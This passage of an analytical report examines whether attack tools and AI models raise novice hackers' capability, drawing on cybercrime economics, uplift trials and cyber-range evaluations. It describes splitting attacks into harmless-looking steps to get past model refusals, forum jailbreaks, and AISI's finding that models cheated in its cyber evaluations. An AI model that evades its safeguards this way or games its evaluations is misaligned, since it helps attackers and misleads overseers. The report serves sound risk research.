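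StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing, acknowledges this bias but argues that it "can only pull a number toward zero". That is wrong, because the bias can also push a number below zero. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 10 days before publication, 5 days before, 5 days after, 300 days after and 700 days after. The median is 5 days after publication. A chart drawn 100 days after publication would omit the last two flaws, and its median would be 5 days before publication. The mean would also fall, from 198 days after publication to about 3 days before.

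A fair comparison would give every year's flaws the same amount of time, for example by counting only attacks in the first 90 days. Another option is survival analysis, which includes flaws that nobody has attacked yet as unfinished cases. The Cyentia Institute uses it this way for unpatched flaws.

Another problem is that the Clock takes its publication dates from CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, where a flaw may appear long after somebody has described it elsewhere. If a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 March, attacks begin on 5 March and the CVE entry follows on 10 March, the Clock will count an ordinary attack as a zero-day. Jericho reports that the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database he works on, had 89. He has an interest in promoting his employer's data, and he admits he can't prove that the trend is skewed without the Clock's raw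 data. But a gap that large shows that the count depends heavily on how zero-days are defined.

VulnCheck's own figures show a much smaller change than the Clock's. Of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in 2024, attackers had used 23.6% on or before the day of publication. In 2025 the share was about 29%. VulnCheck groups flaws by the year in which evidence of exploitation first appeared, so its figures include late attacks on old flaws. The Clock's share, according to Resilient Cyber, rose from 16.1% for 2018 to 67.2% for the first part of 2026. That 67.2% is almost the same as the one-month figure in the example above, where attackers' behaviour never changed. This makes the Clock's forecast of a one-minute median by 2028 hard to take seriously, though it doesn't prove that the real increase is zero.

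Some of the acceleration is probably real. xm4ch1ne took the Mandiant figures from successive reports, so each group of flaws probably had a similar amount of time to be attacked. The interval still fell from 63 days to below zero, though better detection of zero-days may explain part of that.

Even a real increase in zero-days would be weak evidence about novices, however, because attackers need skill, money or connections to find a flaw before it is public or obtain an exploit for it privately. Novices mostly depend on what happens after a flaw is published. Google found that attackers had begun using 12% of already public flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to StackHawk. Those percentages presumably cover only flaws that were eventually attacked. Organisations take around 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited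 vulnerabilities, so a novice who waits a month for somebody else's exploit will still find many unpatched machines.

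## What the earlier cases have in common and where they differ

In this table, M marks a cell based on a count, however imperfect. E marks an estimate or a judgement from partial evidence, and U marks something that nobody seems to know.

| Case | Who gained | Change in attack numbers | Change in damage | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners, 1995 | Intruders who could use the results (E) | No jump; reported incidents up 3% (M) | Unknown (U) | Users still had to break in (E) |
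| Teenagers' worms and floods, 2000–2004 | Novices and modest programmers (E) | Unknown (U) | Up; official figures run from under $200,000 to about $7.5 million a case (E) | Patches, antivirus updates, arrests (E) |
| Metasploit | Attackers at every level of skill (E) | Short bursts after new modules (M) | Unknown (U) | Patches, and the work left after getting in (E) |
| Cracked Cobalt Strike | Mostly organised gangs and state groups (E) | Unknown (U) | Unknown (U) | Takedowns, and a move to other tools (E) |
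| Exploit kits | Mostly people who could find visitors and collect money (E) | Rise unknown; down by more than 90% in 2016 (M) | Up; perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year for Angler (E) | Safer browsers and plug-ins, arrests (E) |
| Booters | Novices, many of them young (E) | Up about 1% a week, 2016–2019 (M) | Unknown; mostly short outages (U) | Seizures and warnings, usually for weeks (M) |
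| Mirai's source code | Many small operators, a few large ones (E) | More botnets, but no lasting doubling of infected devices (M) | Up; some victims lost millions (E) | Too few devices, clean-ups (E) |
| EternalBlue | States and some criminals (E) | WannaCry went from about six organisations to over 200,000 machines (M) | Up by billions of dollars (E) | Patches, and a web address that stopped WannaCry (E) |
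| Leaked ransomware builders | Experienced attackers more than novices (E) | Unknown (U) | Unknown (U) | Getting in and getting paid (E) |
| Immediate disclosure of flaws | Unknown (U) | A firm's risk of a first attack up about 64%, volume down 3% to 4% (M) | Unknown (U) | Patches and detection rules (E) |

The disclosure figures come from Ransbotham and Mitra, who report a 49.7% rise in risk. They appear to have read a coefficient of 0.497 as a percentage, but it is on a logarithmic scale, so the increase is e^0.497 − 1, or about 64%.

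Researchers have counted attacks in seven of the ten cases, but nobody has measured who benefited from the tools, or how much the damage changed, in any of the ten. A claim about novices requires both measurements, so the table is poor evidence that novices do little harm. It is better evidence that damage doesn't rise in step with the number of attacks. Booters launched millions of attacks, mostly on home connections, while most of the damage from EternalBlue came from two worms.

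### Why most possible attacks never happen

About two billion people were online in 2011. Most of them ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% a year had an account hijacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain the gap. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, everyone with a bad password should be in trouble. But an attacker who goes after millions of strangers can't see who has the bad password, and has to pay for all the failures too. The attack makes sense only if

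average gain per person attacked > average cost per person attacked,

where both averages include the people on whom it fails.

Their example is a bank customer who uses her dog's name as her password and has $100 in her account. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. Because the attack is easy, 100 attackers try it, and they all get into the same account. On average, each makes $1 from a million attempts.

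If a million attempts cost more than $1, some of the 100 will drop out, and if they cost more than $100, nobody will try. The careless customer then keeps her money because the other 999,999 are not worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley add that banks reverse many fraudulent transfers, and that attackers ignore a workable method when an easier one exists. For instance, researchers had found a way to use stolen European bank cards without the PIN, but European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection.

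### When an attack costs almost nothing

To see what cheaper attacks would do in the dog's-name example, we can assume that attackers keep joining as long as their share of the $100 covers their costs.

| Cost of trying a million customers | Attackers who can break even | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| $50 | 2 | $100 |
| $1 | 100 | $100 |
| 1 cent | 10,000 | $100 |

The first fall in cost creates a new crime. Further falls bring in 5,000 times as many attackers, who in total steal no more than the first two did. Mirai followed a somewhat similar pattern after its code leaked, when many more operators competed for much the same devices.

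But this is only one bad habit. Other people use a football team or a birthday, and Florêncio and Herley point out that everyone can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. If there were 1,000 such habits, each worth $100 to attackers, a general fall in costs could raise losses from nothing to $100,000. You could learn very little from a count of attackers about which of these two things was happening.

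Lower costs also make it easier to choose victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes an attacker who looks for visible signs, such as a postcode or an occupation, that somebody is worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, a success brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $50. The attacker then needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, so the signs must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. That is demanding, since a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If each attempt costs 50 cents, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the signs need to be only five times as common.

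The constraint disappears when attacks cost nothing. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley told a workshop in 2010 that when rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible". Herley doubts that costs ever get that low, because spam would then overwhelm all other traffic. A script may find victims almost for free, but somebody still has to turn access into money. To empty a bank account, a thief usually needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form the bank can't reverse. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Guessing a password for free doesn't help a thief who has to spend $120 to move $100.

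The argument fits the exploit-kit trade well. Herley cites a going rate of $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in rich countries. The small Blackhole customer in the earlier invented example spent $850 to infect 10,000 machines and could have resold them for $1,000 to $1,800. That is a modest profit, far less than the $87,000 that ransomware seemed likely to bring in. The argument also fits LockBit, where more than half of the affiliates apparently earned nothing despite having working ransomware.

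Ransomware as a whole fits this pattern less well. Herley gave it one sentence, noting that it works best on people without good backups. But a company's files may be worthless to anyone else, and ransomware lets a criminal sell them back to the company. LockBit took in about $500 million, while Herley cited estimates of tens of millions of dollars a year for all the world's spammers. So the difficulty of getting paid does limit attackers, but someone can remove that limit without improving any hacking tool.

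Florêncio and Herley also leave out people who attack for revenge, curiosity or fame, including the teenage worm writers and most booter customers. A version of their argument may still apply to booter customers if the gain is satisfaction instead of money. Most of vDOS's PayPal customers did not switch to Bitcoin, so a small inconvenience was apparently enough to put them off.

### Why old exploits last

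Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the cost of making a new exploit. Their mass attackers pay this cost up front and then earn money from machines that still have the flaw. As people install patches, the number of these machines falls:

machines still open after time t = N × θ × e^(−λt)

Here N is the number of machines, θ is the share with the flaw at the start and λ is the speed of patching. Attackers don't pay for a new exploit until income from the old one has fallen far enough to justify it. The wait is longer if the new exploit costs more and shorter if it opens many additional machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program should be rare, because it mostly opens machines that the first one can already enter.

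They tested this by comparing pairs of attacks on similar machines, using Symantec's records from more than a million computers over up to three years. When the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the second was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. Even at 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, and the public exploit code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other. One pair of flaws is weak evidence, but it is what the model predicts when a new exploit takes almost no work to develop. If new exploits took no work at all, the model would allow for an attacker who uses every available flaw, which is the assumption Allodi and colleagues set out to replace.

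Allodi found a similar pattern in a Russian criminal market, where half of the exploits in kits were at least 294 days old when they first appeared, compared with 75 days for exploits sold on their own. The median price was $400 for a kit and $3,000 for an exploit sold on its own. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds of finding it in mass attacks halved. A novice with little money would therefore mostly have attacked flaws that were already close to a year old.

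The theory does not easily explain Angler, which repeatedly added new Flash exploits in 2015. Its operators may have had to, because they were competing for customers as well as victims. The simplest version of the full model explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and antivirus records probably over-represent old exploits.

Allodi and colleagues concede that much the same pattern could also arise if very few people can write a reliable exploit, but they think this unlikely because several sellers compete in the underground markets. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If attackers reuse old exploits because these still work, making new ones somewhat cheaper should change little until the old ones fail. If they reuse them because nobody is available to write more, any tool that can write exploits should have an effect quickly.

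### Running the business

*Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercrime as a start-up business that passes through six stages. Exploit kits and Mirai fit these stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Exploit kits | Mirai after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Browsers full of flawed plug-ins | Devices with factory passwords |
| Barriers to entry | Rent, later a criminal reputation | Setting up and running servers |
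| Path to scale | Buying more visitors | Infected devices finding others |
| Bottlenecks | Good visitors, getting paid | Finding a paying use for the botnet |
| Ineffective defenders | Slow updates | Owners who never notice |
| Saturation | Not clearly reached before the collapse | Operators fighting over devices |

The barriers can also rise. Until police arrested a prominent member in 2013, anyone could register at the Russian market that Allodi studied. The market then expelled inactive members and admitted only people who could prove their standing as hackers or had a trusted member vouch for them. Allodi needed more than six months of activity in related forums to get back in, and a beginner would presumably have found it no easier.

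Money is another constraint. Criminals can't raise venture capital, so they have to pay for new products out of their profits. The blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". That may be why so few criminals develop their own exploits, although Fedotov's broker found $450,000 to buy them.

The six stages are useful as a checklist, but they are hard to prove wrong because they contain no numbers and almost any outcome fits one of them. Booters, for example, were still growing in early 2019, and the framework gives no way to tell whether they were about to reach saturation or were years away from it.

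Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, similarly describe a trade that has become industrialised, where most of the work is dull maintenance of shared infrastructure, such as replacing blocked domains, restarting servers and answering customers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how this came about. Early tools were hard to use, so sellers began charging for help with them, then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. Later, some gangs could run their tools with a few badly paid employees who had almost no technical skill.

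So packaged tools may have brought novices into crime as staff of organised gangs. The table would not show them, because their work appears as the gang's attacks.

If maintenance is the main burden, police can do some good just by creating more of it. The booter seizures only partly support this. Nearly half of the booters in the first wave never came back, but the others typically returned within a day, so their operators could evidently handle the extra work. The agreement between this theory and the booter evidence is also weaker support than it seems, because Collier and Thomas worked on both.

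### Differences that matter for prediction

Attack services seem to make novices more dangerous than free code does, at least at first, even though police can't recall code once it's released. Webstresser's customers ordered far more attacks than Akamai saw from Mirai botnets, probably because people who used the free code had to run it themselves. Some of Mirai's operators also supplied booters, so the sign to watch for after a leak is the first cheap service built on the code.

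People who attack for mischief face fewer limits than those who attack for profit because they don't need to turn the attack into money, although they also give up more easily. Neither motive limits how much damage an attack can do. Even if WannaCry cost only a tenth of the lowest global estimate, its victims lost nearly 3,000 times as much as the attackers collected. A theory based on the attacker's profit can help predict which attacks people will attempt, but it is a poor guide to how much harm each one will do.

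The cases differ in whether attackers can run out of targets. Mirai's operators had to compete for devices, but after one booter customer knocks a home connection offline, another can do the same the next day. Additional novices should therefore add more harm where they don't have to compete for targets. Ransomware is probably somewhere in between, because a company that has just paid a ransom may have less money and better backups.

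Patching speed affects novices more than experts because novices attack later. Suppose an expert attacks one day after a patch comes out, a novice attacks on day 30, and the share of unpatched machines halves at regular intervals.

| Time for half the machines to be patched | Still open to the expert | Still open to the novice |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 69% |
| 5 days | 87% | 1.6% |

Faster patching removes about an eighth of the expert's targets and nearly all of the novice's. Automatic browser updates hurt the cheaper exploit kits in roughly the same way. Many owners never update their home routers and cameras, so these devices stay vulnerable to both experts and novices. A tool that gave novices an exploit on the first day would remove most of the difference between the two groups, whether AI or a human expert wrote it.

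### The problem with famous cases

Most of these cases are included because they became famous, which is a serious objection to drawing general conclusions from them. Suppose 100 attack tools appear and five lead to disaster. Someone who studies the ten best-remembered tools will probably include all five and conclude that half of such tools lead to disaster, when the true share is 5%.

Less selective samples look milder. Most Metasploit modules target flaws with no recorded attacks, and most flaws with public exploit code in the Cyentia Institute's data had none either. Some attacks surely went unrecorded, but most ready-made exploits seem never to lead to much. Florêncio and Herley mention two cases in which many systems were unpatched but the feared disaster never came. A study they cite found that fewer than 40% of administrators had installed the patch against the Slapper worm. Nearly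 half of the servers that translate Internet names into addresses were still unpatched when Dan Kaminsky disclosed a major flaw in that system in 2008. But these two cases are also famous, and Florêncio and Herley chose them to support their argument.

Choosing famous cases can also hide harm, since quiet thefts and small firms that close after an attack rarely become case studies. The descriptions of the attackers are unreliable too. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that victims and others have reasons to call almost every cybercrime "sophisticated", even very ordinary ones. A company looks less careless if an expert broke in. Novices may therefore have carried out some of the attacks that the table credits to skilled people. Police and journalists made the opposite mistake when they called Jaschan a script kiddie.

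Picking tools at random would solve only part of this problem. If one tool in 50 leads to a disaster, a random sample of ten would contain no disasters about 82% of the time and make the tools look safer than they are. Famous cases are better for showing how bad the outcomes can get. To find out how often disasters happen, someone would have to track every tool, including the forgotten ones, on a complete list such as the 70 exploit kits that Trend Micro's researchers named.

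## Trials of how much AI helps novices

A randomised trial avoids the bias that comes from studying famous cases. Researchers recruit people, give a randomly chosen half of them the tool and set everyone the same tasks, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the tool.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned such a trial from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with access to AI and half without (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The AI users worked with leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

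The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. RAND compared novices with more technical participants, some of whom had a background in security.

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
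| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody did, with or without AI | Almost nobody did, with or without AI |

Most of the gains in completing whole chains were not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed. Differences of this size could be due to chance, for example if more of the capable participants happened to be assigned to the AI group.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If so, AI may increase the number of active attackers even where it barely changes their success rate, because a beginner who would have given up in the first hour keeps going. The trial couldn't measure this increase directly, since everyone in it had already agreed to try.

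Chatbots refused requests from half of the AI users. Of those users, 40%, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals therefore slowed people down, and the same models without safeguards might have helped them more.

### What a trial of 157 people can detect

With about 78 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points, such as a rise from 39% to 61%. It will usually miss a smaller effect.

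Splitting the participants by skill makes the results less certain. If half were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, the true difference would have to be about 32 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An observed gain of 18 points would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. RAND would have needed about 120 novices in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

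The chatbots may still have helped novices, even though the trial found "no significant uplift". But an enormous effect on the easiest chain is unlikely, because even a trial this small would have clearly shown AI raising novices' success rate from 10% to 90%.

A different problem with the harder chains is that almost nobody finished them. Suppose AI raised a person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. In a group of 78 AI users, there would still be a 46% chance that nobody succeeded. Among 10,000 real attackers, the same change would mean 100 break-ins instead of 10. A trial of this size can't reliably detect rare successes, and the earlier cases suggest that a few of them can cause most of the damage.

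A biology trial from the same year had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so about four people succeeded with AI and five without it. One more success in the AI group would have removed nearly all the difference.

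RAND's speed figures are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who completed a challenge. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers with AI were less able on average than those without it, and AI's true speedup was greater than 2.2 times.

### The same challenges with an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up that largely superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only a little, to deal with unresponsive programs.

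A chatbot suggests commands, but the user has to run them, copy back any error messages, and decide whether the next suggestion makes sense. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries something else if they fail. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. A novice who follows a chatbot's advice and gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole attack only about 12% of the time, while an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time.

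RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so its comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would have separated the two effects. The steps the novices had to carry out themselves were probably an important obstacle, but the newer models were also better at hacking.

The first trial's result was soon outdated, largely because the trial took so long to run and publish. Its newest models dated from August 2025, the last participants finished in January 2026, and RAND published the results at the end of May. They were already out of date by then, since the follow-up describes what agents could do in April. AISI estimates that the length of the security tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. If it doubles every four months, it would have grown nearly fivefold in the nine months between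 August and May.

However, the follow-up tested agents, and no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve these challenges. That is reasonable, but the researchers knew that every challenge had a solution and could recognise a stuck program, which a real beginner might not. They also saw one model save time and money by building on a previous model's progress against the same target, so some runs may not have started from scratch. A model also has less reason to refuse an exercise on a practice machine than an attack on a hospital.

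Even with those reservations, the follow-up suggests that novices no longer have to wait for someone else to write an exploit. According to Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code can write and run code that exploits known vulnerabilities on demand, so novices could attack almost as early as experts.

### Splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, studied small, opportunistic attacks that a beginner might realistically attempt. The researchers designed eight tasks covering five categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They broke each task into steps that looked harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

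Ten models from four families rarely refused these steps, even though they recognised the safety concerns when asked about them separately. Most models produced complete, working code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini produced the code closest to ready for use.

The researchers also studied 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. The novices used model-written code in some attempts and only the internet in the others.

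| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps completed with the code | 0.88 | 0.16 to 1.71 |
| Chance that a random person with the code does better than one without it, combining the eight tasks | 59% (50% would mean no difference) | 46% to 72% |
| Tasks on which the code group got further | 7 of 8 | Not applicable |

The first result is statistically significant and the second is not. Che and colleagues attribute the difference to having only eight tasks to combine. That is plausible, because 101 attempts average about 13 per task, or perhaps six or seven in each group. If the code made no difference, one group or the other would still do better on at least seven of the eight tasks about 7% of the time by chance. Together, these results are fair evidence of a small benefit.

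Someone who gets one step further in an attack and then stops does no more harm than before, unless that step is itself harmful. But if the code gets people past the step where most of them used to fail, it could greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of that gain may be a statistical effect. If the researchers identified the weaker participants by their scores without the code, some of them had just had a bad attempt and would have done better on another attempt even without it.

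The result is also limited because the researchers did some of the hardest thinking when they prepared the steps. A novice who doesn't understand an attack may not know which harmless-looking requests to make. But somebody could write down the steps once and share them with thousands of people, much as experts have shared exploits since the 1990s. An agent may also be able to plan the steps itself.

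### The newest models

By late 2026, testers were mostly measuring what models could do without human help. AISI does this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack along a route the designers planted. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that performance rises steadily each time the computing budget is multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. A model that failed may therefore have succeeded with a larger computing budget.

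In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which follows many standard security practices and has no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

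| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is very probably above 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs were on the same one. The median cost is about a third of what a month of Blackhole cost in 2012, but the public can't buy the same thing, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

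Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes another important limit, a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders with a foothold. A novice would first have to get that foothold or buy it from someone who sells access to company networks. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

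The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels don't reliably show how difficult a challenge is for an AI model, but the improvement is still clear. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

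It found another in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, the kind of flaw exploit kits depended on. But Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps code on a web page away from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second exploit to get past the sandbox. So, at least in this test, the browser protections that helped end the exploit-kit trade were still an obstacle.

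OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. OpenAI applies that rating if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

AISI considers its results consistent with the rating, while Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These findings are compatible because a network can follow many good practices and still be easier to enter than those targets.

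Safeguards matter more for novices than for experts, who can do more of the work themselves. According to Thesis9, OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users. Such restrictions don't apply to open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on security tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Opus 4.5 came just before one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, so an open-weight model could probably solve at least some of them too. But AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

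### Defenders, real targets and getting away with it

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or tried to remove them. The earlier ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and RAND's challenges used passive targets. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, an effect that a test of attackers alone can't measure.

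Irregular comes closest to testing this, with tasks on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did better than Sol in the company's other tests. This suggests that AI models have recently improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden. That weakness may especially hurt novices, because an expert can notice that the defenders have reacted and change the plan, while a novice may not understand what went wrong.

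A small firm or school with no security team, where nobody looks at the alerts overnight, may resemble a passive test range fairly closely. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, though, and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through.

Cheating by models also makes test scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a quirk of the test may score well without being able to succeed elsewhere. But a shortcut that also works on real systems is as useful to a criminal as the route the testers intended.

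Participants and models could also succeed in these tests without collecting a ransom, laundering it or hiding from the police. A novice whose agent reliably breaks into networks could still fail to make money, as many of LockBit's affiliates did. Someone who only wants to cause damage has less left to do after breaking in, but still risks arrest.

The results also depend on what AI is compared with. RAND compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and Che and colleagues compared model-written code with the internet. Neither compared AI with a service that a novice could already rent. A novice who wants to knock an opponent offline can already use a cheap booter, so AI adds very little. For someone who wants to get into a company's network, the alternatives in 2026 are harder to use or more expensive, so AI could help much more. Attackers are already using AI against such networks,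 and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

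## AI in real attacks by low-skilled people

Two large studies of how criminals use AI seem to disagree. A study of criminal forums found little sign that AI was making beginners more capable. A study of accounts banned by Anthropic found that AI-assisted attackers became more dangerous within a year and that their technical skill mattered surprisingly little.

### What people say on criminal forums

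Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having AI write a program from plain-language requests). They found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

The researchers chose 3,203 of these threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics their software had identified. They used a small AI model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

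About a fifth of the threads the AI model selected had nothing to do with AI, and nearly all of its more specific labels were wrong. It had labelled 106 threads as describing a barrier that AI helped somebody overcome, but the researchers rightly ignored that count. The model's selection also over-represented long discussions of AI coding, which were rare in the random sample. That bias strengthens the finding about novices, because the researchers looked hardest where success stories were most likely and still found hardly any.

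Many beginners asked for free access to "dark AI", meaning chatbots such as WormGPT that are advertised as having no safety rules. People who tried these chatbots reported that the generated code didn't work without a lot of expert guidance. The makers of one admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". For actual attacks, beginners mostly stuck with the ready-made scripts the forums already offered cheaply or for free.

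People who could already program gained more from AI than novices did, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Even they mostly used it for ordinary coding, often in their day jobs. AI had a bigger effect on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which depend on producing large amounts of text and images.

Safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards people can get around add enough trouble to discourage large-scale use.

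They later extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as software companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished an AI-assisted program often found that they couldn't make money from it. The extended collection has 175,290 threads, so AI-related threads rose from about 2,600 a month to 11,000, unless the update also added older ones. The researchers still saw no major disruption of hacking.

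The evidence for 2026 is thinner because they read only 575 threads from the update. If one AI-related thread in 1,000 described a beginner's successful break-in, the 77,000 new threads would contain about 77 such accounts, but a random sample of 575 would miss all of them 56% of the time. The AI model had picked 548 of the threads they read, which should have made finding such an account more likely than in a random sample.

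Hughes and colleagues also argue that if AI worked well for hacking, a trade in AI hacking tools and guides would have developed on the forums. Such a trade did develop for exploit kits and booters. But someone who can subscribe to a commercial AI agent has less need to buy anything from a forum. The researchers accept that people with profitable methods have a reason to keep quiet, and that studying open forums reveals little about closed groups. The lack of a trade in AI hacking tools is therefore weaker evidence about agents than a similar lack would have been about exploit kits.

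### The accounts that Anthropic banned

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 actions using 482 techniques. They then gave each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

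| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the request, and access through an agent or a programming interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm |

Risk formulas usually multiply such parts, so an attack with no victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted the score to flag working malware before anyone used it. An account can therefore score well above zero without having harmed anyone. A high score means the account deserves attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

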